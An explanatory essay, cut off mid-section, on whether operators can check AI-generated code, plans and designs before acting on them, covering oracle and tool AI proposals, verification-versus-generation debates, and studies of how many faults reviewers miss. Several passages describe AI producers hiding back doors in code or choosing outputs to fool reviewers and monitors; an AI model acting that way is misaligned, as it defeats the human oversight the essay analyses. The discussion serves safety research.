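# Acting on AI-generated plans and artifacts that people cannot verify

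## What it means to act on an output you cannot check

An AI system can now produce a program, a molecule or a business plan that the people who asked for it have no practical way to check in full before using it. Suppose an electricity grid company asks such a system for better software to decide which power stations run at which hour. The company receives 900,000 lines of code, along with a claim that the program will cut fuel costs by four per cent and keep every cable within its safe load. An engineer reading 300 lines an hour would need 3,000 hours to read it all, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Even then, the engineer might not know what the program would do if two stations failed at once, but the company still has to decide whether to run it.

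The *output* is whatever the AI system hands over for someone to act on, here the code. It could also be a design, a molecule, a move in a game or a plan. The *producer* is the AI system that made the output. The *operator* is the person or organisation that decides whether to put the output into effect, here the grid company. To *verify* an output is to establish, before acting on it, that it will do what the operator wants without causing serious harm.

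The second half of that definition is usually harder to check. The company can see over a few weeks whether fuel costs fall, but "nothing seriously harmful" is a claim about everything the program might ever do, including in weather that comes once in ten years. The words "before acting" also matter, because many things are easy to check afterwards, provided the operator can survive and repair the harm.

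The operator's approval step is the *human filter*, which should let good outputs through and stop bad ones. Its *miss rate* is the share of bad outputs that it lets through. An operator who approves everything has a miss rate of 100 per cent, while one who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero but gets nothing from the producer. To do better than either, the operator needs some information that tells good outputs from bad ones, which is scarce when the operator cannot check the outputs.

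### Why an operator cannot verify

Sometimes people cannot check an output because there is too much to read. A competent engineer might understand any single page of the grid program, but could still miss a fault in how two files 400,000 lines apart affect each other. More readers help, up to a point.

Other outputs are short but require knowledge the operator lacks. A hospital pharmacist who receives a one-page recipe for making a scarce drug can understand every word and still be unable to tell whether the fourth step leaves a toxic residue. A process chemist probably could, so the hospital can hire one. But some outputs are beyond even the best human experts. For example, the best chess engines play moves that no grandmaster can fully explain.

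Sometimes the output is short and easy to understand, but people cannot check it because its success depends on future events. Suppose a retailer asks for a strategy and gets the advice to cut prices by a tenth in the northern cities and hold them everywhere else. Whether this pays depends on how competitors respond, which they have not yet decided.

Many real outputs suffer from a bit of each, but it is worth asking which one dominates, because the remedies do not carry over. Fifty extra readers would be useful for the grid program; for the pricing plan they would supply fifty opinions. (Researchers also dispute how far checking is easier than producing in general, and how much reviewers catch when they do read is a matter for measurement.)

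### Proposals that leave the acting to people

Much of the worry about acting on AI outputs that people cannot check comes from writing about AI systems far more capable than people. Several authors proposed that such systems only answer questions and that humans take all the actions, in order to get the benefit of the systems without most of the danger.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied Oracle AI, which only answers questions or makes predictions and takes no actions itself. People ask the questions and act on the answers, so the oracle affects the world only through them. Armstrong et al. thought that even this narrow arrangement presented considerable challenges, and they analysed and criticised various methods of controlling the oracle.

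Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gave the person a larger role. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and was criticising a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI. His model for a safer system, which he called "tool AI", was Google Maps. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings to see another, or ignore it. In Karnofsky's sketch, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a fixed body of data *D*. The agent then carries out *A*, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what *A* is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well. Karnofsky conceded that a tool might misread the question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason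 to expect it to deceive the user deliberately.

This means relying heavily on the summary. A driver can judge a suggested route because she knows roughly where the town is, and because a bad route delays her by twenty minutes. A summary of the grid program that left nothing out might be nearly as long as the program, and to use a short one, the company would have to trust whatever decided what to leave out.

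Karnofsky had little faith in review alone. Elsewhere in the same essay, he imagined a team with a formal argument that its superhuman agent is safe. A hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument, and the team switches the agent on. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90 per cent, largely because complex plans tend to fail when nobody can try them out and correct them. He said that he had no tight argument for the number. His reasoning suggests that the human step in tool AI should include trying things out as well as reading the display.

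A later paper, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), tries to make the answers themselves more trustworthy. It suggests using a language model as a predictor of what able human researchers would write, rather than of what other AI systems would write, because those systems might not be safe. The predicted researchers only have to work out what to do, and real people then carry it out.

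Hubinger and colleagues advise against letting the predictor choose actions directly, and their reason also applies to anyone who approves a plan because its forecast looks good. A model that predicts camera images predicts only what the camera will show. If a thief is going to steal a diamond and put a screen in front of the camera, the forecast can look just like the forecast for a diamond that stays in its vault. Hubinger and colleagues therefore would not trust a prediction that the world will look fine after somebody deploys a superhuman AI system, but they would probably trust a prediction that it will be ruined. So a bad forecast gives an operator more reason to stop than a good one gives to go ahead.

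Hubinger and colleagues also ran into a small version of the operator's problem. They gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) and asked it to continue. It wrote that no single solution exists. When they changed the title to make the document look like a technical report from ARC, a research group, the model wrote the opening of a report announcing a full solution. As they note, this produces a document that claims to solve the problem. You cannot tell from the claim whether the document is even the model's best attempt.

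In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. They acknowledge that its answers would still affect the world because users act on them, and that a prediction can help make itself true, as an election forecast might. In scientific work, the system would hold several competing theories and suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish them, which people would then perform or simulate. People could also question any part of an explanation and get a more detailed one, but Bengio and colleagues expect many of the system's quick answers to stay partly opaque, as an expert's intuitions do.

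Bengio and colleagues are the least inclined of the four to rely on the user's approval. They want a separate instance of the system to estimate how likely a proposed action is to do harm, block the action if the estimate is too high, and refer doubtful cases to a human. One of their reasons is that an untrustworthy AI agent helping with research might propose code with back doors that people could not detect, which is a worse form of the grid company's problem.

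### Hands without judgement

If someone asks an oracle what code to load into a warehouse robot and then loads it, the robot does just what it would have done if the AI system had loaded the code itself. The standing objection to leaving the acting to people is that a person who carries out what they cannot assess adds little judgement. Having a person act instead of the AI system makes things safer only to the extent that the person would refuse bad outputs more often than good ones.

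There is a reasonable defense of oracles, even when people follow all their answers. A capable agent is dangerous because it chooses its outputs for their effects, and so adjusts them to get around whatever the operator is likely to do. An oracle whose answers depend only on what is true doesn't make this adjustment. People may be foolish to follow it everywhere, but their obedience doesn't make the oracle steer them.

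That seems right, but only for oracles that somebody has actually built this way, and an operator who has only the output can't easily tell whether that is the case. The argument also works better for questions of fact than for "what should we do?". Bengio and colleagues warn that asking even their own system for plans of action could bring back some of the risks of an agent. The argument also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. A producer with no intent to harm anyone can still misunderstand what the grid company needs and cause a blackout.

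### What the operator's answer can change

How much the operator contributes also depends on when they become involved. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify the possible arrangements using a model from the theory of computation, in which a machine can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. Computer scientists also call this source an "oracle", but here the oracle is the human, not the AI. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead the machine to different final outputs. Stopping the machine does not count as a different output.

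| Arrangement | What the person can do | Planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | No real queries: let the result stand or stop it | Take the one route on offer, or ignore it |
| Endpoint action | One real query, at the end, whose answer is the final output | Choose between the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient one and others |
| Involved interaction | More than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance | Say "I want to visit my sibling", answer questions about dates and luggage, and perhaps end up on a train |

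A company that only accepts or rejects a finished program is doing trivial monitoring, even if it holds many meetings first. If it asks for three programs and picks one, that is endpoint action. If its engineers work on the design with the producer for a month and change it as they go, that is involved interaction. Most of the hard cases of acting on an output you cannot check are trivial monitoring, and some are endpoint action. Karnofsky's driver, who keeps changing the settings until she likes the route, has moved towards involved interaction.

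A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so twenty of them can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, outcomes. In principle, a producer could instead present a finished version of every outcome and let the operator choose one at the end, but Chiodo and colleagues observe that no human could manage such a choice, whereas answering twenty questions is easy enough.

Chiodo and colleagues use "trivial" as a technical term, and they allow that the power to stop a machine may be crucial for safety. But they expect failures in which the person trusts the machine too readily, gets tired, or lacks the courage or authority to stop it. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with nothing for the employee at the wheel to do. Its software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but did not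 warn the employee until 0.2 seconds before it. The employee, who was allegedly watching a phone, bore the legal liability, and Uber bore none.

Endpoint action concentrates the risk in one decision, so an incomprehensible output or a badly designed display does more damage. Involved interaction gives the person the most influence but makes it harder to say afterwards who was responsible for what. It can also be shallow, since many small exchanges may barely change the output. An operator who understands the grid but can only say stop may well do more good than one who guesses the answers to forty questions about it.

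### Checks an operator can try

The grid company can try several methods before it decides whether to approve the code, though which ones are useful depends on the kind of output. It can have people read the code, or at least the parts where a fault would do most harm. It can test the program on sampled cases, or ask for a machine-checkable proof that the program meets a written specification. Someone with a new molecule or protein can make a little of it and measure it in the laboratory. A player who follows a game engine can look at the results of many finished games, and a manager who follows a strategy will also see results, though perhaps years too late. Any of these operators can use another AI system to look for faults, and can find out how often the same producer has been right before. They can also use the output in a small share of cases first and keep a way to undo it.

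## Deciding what kind of check an output allows

Before choosing among these checks, the grid company should ask what evidence would show that the program is good, and when that evidence would be available. Outputs fall roughly into four groups, depending on the answer.

A computer can check some outputs exactly. For example, a short program can check whether every row, column and box in a finished sudoku holds the digits 1 to 9 once. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the harder example of finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one. The problem suits AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks on a large scale. However odd a packing looks, a program can confirm that the eleven hexagons fit without overlapping and measure the one around them, though this does not prove that no smaller one exists. The operator can let a computer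 check outputs like these, regardless of how the producer found them.

Other outputs call for a quick trial. A box maker who receives a formula for a new glue can mix a litre, stick fifty boxes together and hang weights from them the same afternoon. She should make the trial as harsh as the conditions the glue will meet, though the glue may still fail later in a damp warehouse. Wei observes that laypeople can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working. They can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords, so a quick trial may show that an output works without showing that it is safe.

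Some plans take seconds to propose but years to check. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, whose effects on health would take years to learn. For such plans, the operator needs outcome data, preferably from a few people first, and should decide at the start which results would make her stop.

Finally, the results of some outputs never show whether the output was good. A finance minister who cuts a tax on an AI system's advice can't see how the economy would have done without the cut. If growth rises by half a point, the cause might be the tax cut, the oil price or a recovery in a neighbouring country. Failures can be just as hard to interpret. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, imagines 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that can launch only once. The launch fails, and the man who built the backup yellow connector widget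 doesn't know whether he did his job correctly. For such outputs, the operator has to rely on the argument for them and on the producer's record on questions that people could score. She can also reduce how much depends on them.

An operator can sometimes get an output that allows a better check by asking for something else. Nobody can check the 900,000-line grid program exactly, but the company could have it draw up tomorrow's schedule, then use a small separate program to check that the planned power meets the forecast demand and that every cable stays within its load. If the company did this each day, it would need to trust the large program much less. It would still need a backup schedule for days when the check fails, and the check would catch only violations of limits that somebody had written down.

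### Why puzzles make checking look easy

How much this sorting helps depends on how many useful outputs are easier to check than to produce. Researchers disagree sharply about how many are, partly because they draw different lessons from computer science.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" comes with a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. For example, does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90? Someone who answers yes can give 83 as evidence, and a single division confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Finding 83 takes longer. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no published method could find them from their 600-digit product in any useful time on today's computers. Sudoku is similar, if you allow grids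 of any size.

P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without help. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are easier to check than to find, but nobody has proved it.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people conclude too much from this. NP contains, by definition, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. So it shows only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy, which is much less impressive.

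The short evidence is guaranteed to exist only when the answer is "yes". Suppose the grid company asks whether any pattern of weather and demand would make its program overload a cable. If the answer is yes, the pattern itself is the evidence, and one run of the program confirms it. The company hopes the answer is no, but that claim covers every possible pattern, and there may be no short way to show it.

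### The program that halts

Wentworth also gave an example where producing is trivial but checking is impossible in general. A program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but no method can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

To prove that no method can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will halt, suppose that one could. Somebody could then write a contrary program, which reads the text of another program and uses the method to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the method predicts that it would halt, the contrary program runs forever, and otherwise it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the method predicts, so the method is wrong.

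One reply is that an operator only has to judge the program in front of her, not every possible program, and she can reject it if she can't tell whether it halts. Paul Christiano, who founded the research group ARC, made this point using the example of a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts if it finds one. If he had asked for a program that halts and somebody gave him that one, he would just say "try again". On this view, the halting example matters to an operator only if some program is easy to write, halts, and is hard to confirm as halting, and she can't get a clearer one instead.

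Wentworth answered that "try again" works badly when the producer is looking for outputs that will fool the operator, because those outputs will look clear. Christiano thought that somebody could then point out the trick and the operator would see it. He had looked at some results from a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. Wentworth replied that people mostly wouldn't notice the cases where this fails. He also said that juries reach notoriously unreliable verdicts even though they hear each side's lawyer expose the faults in the other's case. Christiano wanted people to look for graded examples, where seeing the fault takes an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours even with help. That would be a good way to make progress, but unfortunately the discussion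 ended there.

The right to reject seems to answer the halting example as it stands, but using it can mean giving up a better result. Suppose the grid company can choose between a clear program that saves one per cent of its fuel and the tangled one, which is supposed to save four. If it chooses the clear program, it gives up a possible further saving of three per cent, and it may not keep doing so if a rival is willing to use programs that are less clear.

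### Evidence from ordinary work

Christiano thinks most people's intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from everyday experience, such as finding it easier to review a paper than to write one, or to tell that software is useful to them than to write it. His case doesn't rest on NP. Wentworth objected that reviewing is easy only because reviewers needn't catch every problem, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that no one would be competent to write papers either if an error in one meant a death sentence.

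Jan Leike was working on alignment at OpenAI when he wrote *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). OpenAI planned to have AI systems do much of the alignment research while people evaluated it, and Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. A football crowd can tell who is winning, though few of them could play at that level. A shopper can choose between two phones that she couldn't build. Companies spend far less time judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it, and if the judgements were worthless, companies that skipped them should be doing better than the rest.

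Leike's figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had separate committees judge the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. The committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77 per cent of the time. If each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the share NeurIPS takes, they would have agreed on 62.5 per cent by chance. So twelve hours of review provides some information, but not much, and two committees may also agree because they share a blind spot.

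Leike lists exceptions himself. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in the pills without laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood the market. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell from the encrypted data that the picture shows a dog. In the 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he doubted whether anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good.

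Two of his exceptions apply to AI-generated code. The first is code that a malicious system wrote to get past the reviewer. Such a system could plant a back door in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in the model's training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would miss it. A reader of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's essays, thought that this exception ruins the whole principle, because choosing whatever looks good to a reviewer also favours whatever fools the reviewer. The second exception is code that nobody dares to run before reviewing it. Leike suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it, in which case the producer has saved the operator no work.

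### The air conditioner with one hose

Wentworth distrusts everyday experience because people remember only the faults they noticed. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he described a portable air conditioner that averaged 4.7 stars on Amazon. It uses some of the room's air to carry off heat, then blows that air out of the window through a hose. Hot outdoor air leaks into the house to replace it. A second hose would let the machine use outdoor air to carry off the heat instead. None of the reviews Wentworth saw, including the one-star reviews, mentioned the problem. The buyers had felt cool air in front of the machine and assumed it was working well.

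Christiano replied that the loss of efficiency was more like 25 to 30 per cent, and that many buyers might sensibly accept it for the convenience of a single hose. So Wentworth announced a test in *Preregistration* (2022), and hung thermometers around a room to compare the machine as sold with the same machine plus a second hose made of cardboard. He had predicted that the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature would be at least 50 per cent larger with two hoses, and Christiano had predicted 33 to 43 per cent. Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) that the gap was 10 per cent larger with the fan on low and 19 per cent with it on high.

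But the room had also stayed 13.1°F cooler than outdoors with the machine switched off, so a large part of the gap was not due to the machine. When Wentworth took the switched-off room as his baseline, the machine on high cooled it by 2.6°F with one hose and by 5.1°F with two, about twice as much. He warned readers to be suspicious of this result because he had not announced the analysis beforehand. A little suspicion is warranted, since the switched-off test ran in the evening, when it was cooler outside. Subtracting 13.1°F from the two high-fan gaps instead gives 5.6°F and 9.1°F, a ratio of only 1.6.

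Two clever people tried to settle a question about a household appliance, but the number they agreed to measure mostly measured something else. Wentworth's main lesson was that this will happen with whatever measure you choose, especially on your first try. Official measures can have the same problem. In the discussion under his original post, he worked out that the US government's efficiency rating puts about 80 per cent of its weight on a test where it is 83°F outside and 80°F inside, so leaking air hardly matters.

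The story is weaker evidence that buyers can't check things than Wentworth suggests, though. The buyers wanted a cooler room and got one. They failed to notice that a hose costing about $20 would have improved a machine costing $300 to $500, which is very different from failing to notice a serious harm. Most of them could also have followed the explanation if someone had given it, so the fault was hard to find but easy to confirm, as Christiano would expect. The story does show that a hundred satisfied users are poor evidence about a fault that none of them knows to look for.

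Wentworth believes that this is normal. If he picked a random object in his house and researched it deeply, he says, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. He sees this as the main difference between his views and Christiano's, since he thinks Christiano believes that verifying is generally easy. He calls this description of Christiano's view a best guess and doesn't claim that Christiano would put it that way. One commenter objected that Christiano doesn't believe this, and considers it hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

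### Yudkowsky's case against checking powerful plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the charity that Karnofsky had criticised under its earlier name. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, lists 43 reasons to expect that AI systems smarter than people will kill everyone. Points 28 to 30 concern checking. He has in mind an output powerful enough for what he calls a "pivotal act", which would stop anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. The argument runs roughly as follows:

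1. The AI system is smarter than people in the domain where they use it, so they can't mentally go through all the options it considers, or see all the consequences of its outputs (point 28).
2. An output has its consequences by way of the real world, which is huge and which people only partly understand, so they can't tell by inspecting it whether the consequences will be good (point 29).
3. If people can't already perform the pivotal act, the plan for it must use something that the AI system knows and they don't. At the least, it knows that these actions lead to that result (point 30).
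4. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the actions will do (point 30).
5. A system whose plans people could fully foresee would be much weaker than people in that domain. They couldn't even give such a guarantee about an untrustworthy human as smart as themselves (point 30).

Yudkowsky concludes that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and safe to use because people have checked it.

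Most of Yudkowsky's premises are plausible, at least for a system as capable as the one he describes. But "people cannot usefully check" does not follow from "people cannot foresee every effect". A sudoku solver may have tried a million grids that the checker never saw, but the checker can verify the finished grid without them. An engineer who approves a bridge can't foresee everything it will do to the town, but she can work out whether it will carry lorries. People in the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and not understand why the air comes out cold, as Yudkowsky remarks in point 36, but they could still switch it on and feel the air.

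A check can also be useful without catching every bad output. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 outputs are bad, and a check stops 70 of those while wrongly rejecting 45 of the 900 good ones. The operator then acts on 885 outputs, of which 30 are bad. This reduces the share of bad outputs from 10 per cent to about 3.4 per cent, which may be well worthwhile for warehouse software but is far from enough if a single bad output kills everyone.

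So the step follows only if we also assume that the operator can't try the plan on a small scale first and can't tolerate a single miss. Yudkowsky accepts both premises, since his point 3 is that people get only one try at the first really dangerous level of capability. He also thinks a capable system may choose its outputs to deceive, which would raise the miss rate of almost any check. Given those premises, the conclusion looks right to me for pivotal acts, but it doesn't apply to ordinary plans, where operators can usually start small and survive a mistake.

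Christiano replied that the claim about checking is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain. He gave several examples. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that she couldn't have had. Checking that quantum mechanics explains what physicists observe is easier than inventing quantum mechanics. A buyer can run experiments on a computer chip that she couldn't have made. Even if someone deliberately built a useless chip that looked useful, he thought, recognising a good argument against the chip would be much easier than building the chip.

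Christiano says that judging software is easier than writing it if you can use the software, get clear explanations and have the programmer write good tests. He concedes that a machine-learning paper often doesn't contain enough information to judge it by. His critics in the same discussion cited Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians generally accepted the proof, and it took eleven years for someone to find the flaw, even though Kempe wasn't trying to fool anyone. Christiano's examples seem enough to show that people can often check work they couldn't have done, but most of them involve some way of trying the work out, which Yudkowsky says we won't have.

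### What makes a task checkable

It is more useful to ask what makes particular tasks easy to check than to ask who is right in general. Wei lists five properties:

| Property | What it means | What an operator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Reviewers approve different things |
| Fast | Checking one solution takes a few seconds | She can try few alternatives before deciding |
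| Scalable | Many solutions can go through the check at once | She can't ask for a thousand candidates and keep the best |
| Low noise | The check tracks real quality closely | Bad outputs pass by luck |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse | She learns that two outputs pass, but not which to prefer |

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more of these properties a task has, the easier it is to train AI systems on it, because a system can try many solutions during training and get a clear signal from each. He expects that within a few years AI systems will solve every solvable problem that has all five. If he is right, producers will be best at the tasks that operators can check most easily. That is convenient, but an operator who has watched a system succeed at a hundred checkable tasks may be misled into trusting it with an uncheckable one that developers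 could not train it to do as well.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases replace much tedious reading of code. The grid company could spend a month writing down the 500 worst days in its history before it asks for a program. Some of that work would also help it check the next program.

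Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, ranks fields by how hard it is to evaluate work in them. The easiest are "number go up" domains, where a single figure measures success, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. Normal science, such as biology or physics, is harder because people also have to answer fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing and what its result means. But researchers keep correcting their answers through experiments and mathematics, and experts have reached a lot of agreement over the years. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, is the hardest because people think and argue but never get to see the answer. Carlsmith thinks this kind of judgement gives some signal, but he calls humanity's record at it pretty weak.

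A LessWrong reader objected that Carlsmith's essay missed how much normal science depends on conceptual progress. That seems true, and it makes work in his middle group harder to check than it looks, since an experiment can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing, as Wentworth's thermometers did. But Carlsmith classifies work by whether tests can help before people need to evaluate it, not by how much thinking it involves. An idea that is ordinary science for an operator who can wait two years can therefore be conceptual for one who must act on Monday.

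### Questions for placing an output

An operator can place most outputs by asking a few questions before she looks at the output in any detail.

- What would we see if this output were bad? If nobody can name anything, its results probably won't separate good from bad, and collecting more of them won't help.
- When would we see it, and could we still repair the harm by then? For the grid program, the answer is different for fuel costs and for blackouts.
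- Do we need to confirm that one thing is right, or that nothing is wrong?
- Could we ask for something easier to check, such as tomorrow's schedule in place of the program, or a clearer program that saves less?
- How many bad outputs in a hundred could we survive? A check that stops most of them may be plenty for glue and far too weak for a power grid.
- Who would know to look for a fault that we have never heard of? The grid company might ask an engineer from a region that has already been through a very rare storm.

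## Reading the output and what reviewers catch

The grid company's most obvious check is to have an engineer read each change to the program and approve or reject it. What her approval is worth depends on the share *p* of changes that are bad, her miss rate *m*, and the share *f* of good changes that she wrongly rejects. Out of all the changes, she approves a share *pm* that are bad and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) that are good. Among the changes she approves, the bad share is therefore:

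*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose 5 per cent of changes are bad and a reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 50 are bad, and she approves 855 of the 950 good ones. If she catches 60 per cent of the bad changes, 20 of the 875 changes she approves are bad, or 2.3 per cent. If she catches only 10 per cent, 45 of the 900 she approves are bad, or 5 per cent, which is the same rate as before review and the same as if she had rejected every tenth change without reading it.

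Her approval multiplies the odds that a change is bad by *m* / (1 − *f*), the rate at which she approves bad changes divided by the rate at which she approves good ones. This ratio is 0.44 for the first engineer and exactly 1 for the second. A reviewer may therefore reject a lot of work without lowering the odds that the changes she approves are bad.

Reviewers have to be paid, and they reject some good changes. If a bad change does harm *H*, a good one is worth *G* and each review costs *c*, then reading is worthwhile when *p*(1 − *m*)*H* is more than (1 − *p*)*fG* + *c*. For the first engineer, 0.03*H* has to exceed 0.095*G* + *c*, so even if she worked for nothing, a bad change would have to do over three times as much harm as a good one does good. The second engineer's reading is worthwhile only if *H* is more than 19*G*. Since there are 19 good changes for each bad one, the average change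 would then do more harm than good, and the company should reject them all.

Companies rarely know *m*, because they only hear about the faults that somebody eventually finds. Ordinary samples often contain too few defects to help much. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a sample of 100 outputs that contains two defects, where missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. The example is about AI graders, but it applies equally to people. The grid company could get a better estimate by planting faults among ordinary changes, provided it removes them before anyone runs the code.

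### How many faults people find

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each do six small Python tasks with an AI coding agent, and planted faults in some of the work. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed some automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement in the other two. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing the code over, they could read it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

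They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result, a miss rate of 61 per cent. With the *p* and *f* used above, that would reduce the bad share from 5 per cent to 3.4 per cent. On 34 of the 43 missed faults, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an operator learns little by asking a reviewer how sure she is.

The seven programmers who called themselves advanced fixed 57 per cent of their silent faults, and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share of faults fixed also depended on the task, and was 8 per cent in one and 75 per cent in another. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. That doesn't prove that slower reading catches more faults, since the longer time includes fixing them.

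The programmers may also have stopped being careful very quickly. They caught 12 of the 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could easily be off by a lot, but it fits an earlier interview by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which a regular AI user described checking the system's work at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job.

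If that is common, *m* will rise as producers improve. Suppose a better producer cuts the share of bad changes from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the bored engineer now catches 20 per cent of them instead of 60. The share after review is 0.9 per cent. The company is much safer than before, but almost none of that safety comes from her review.

### Accepting wrong answers

Dissanayake's programmers had to look for faults in code, but other researchers have given people a wrong answer and counted how often they accepted it. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes an experiment in which Shaw and Nave gave participants problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked, without knowing that Shaw and Nave had programmed it to give either the correct answer or a confidently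 worded wrong one.

According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone got about 46 per cent of answers right. People with access to a chatbot got 71 per cent right when it was correct and about 31 per cent when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90 per cent of the time and wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time. Reviewers who behaved the same way would reject about 10 per cent of good outputs (*f*) and accept about 80 per cent of bad ones (*m*). If 5 per cent of the outputs they reviewed were bad, about 4.5 per cent of those they accepted would be bad.

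These rates include people who would have given the same answer anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a stricter measure. It counts only cases where a person's first decision differed from the AI system's, and tracks how often the person then switched when the advice was right and when it was wrong. The grid company could copy this by having its engineer write down what she expects a change to do before she sees what the producer says about it.

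An operator who can't check an output should be able to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI system almost always got these wrong. People could decline any question. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the time, while those who could ask for an AI answer declined 3 per cent. In another, access to the AI system reduced correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

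Financial stakes helped a little. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for a right answer, took ten cents for a wrong one and reminded people of this before each question, those with AI access declined to answer 8 per cent of the time instead of 2, and got 16 per cent right instead of 11. People without AI declined 41 per cent of the time at the same stakes. An engineer who could black out a city might be much quicker to say that she can't tell than someone answering film trivia for ten cents, but having AI would still make her less likely to say so.

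People learn to distrust a bad AI adviser if they see the correct answers afterwards. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five hard questions in turn with an AI assistant. The researchers told some assistants always to argue for the right answer and others always to argue for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. When they didn't see it, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the helpful one 38 per cent, so talking to the assistant had not taught them which kind they had.

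This is a problem for outputs whose results come late or never, because their reviewers get no correct answers to learn from. For code, the company can supply those answers. Dissanayake's programmers saw how their first three solutions had done, and their catch rate on silent faults rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, though some of that gain may have come from practice alone.

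### More output than people can read

All these figures are for people who at least looked at the output. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where people reviewed a smaller share of the changes to its code as AI wrote more of them. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of "pull requests" that each of them got accepted. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it goes in.)

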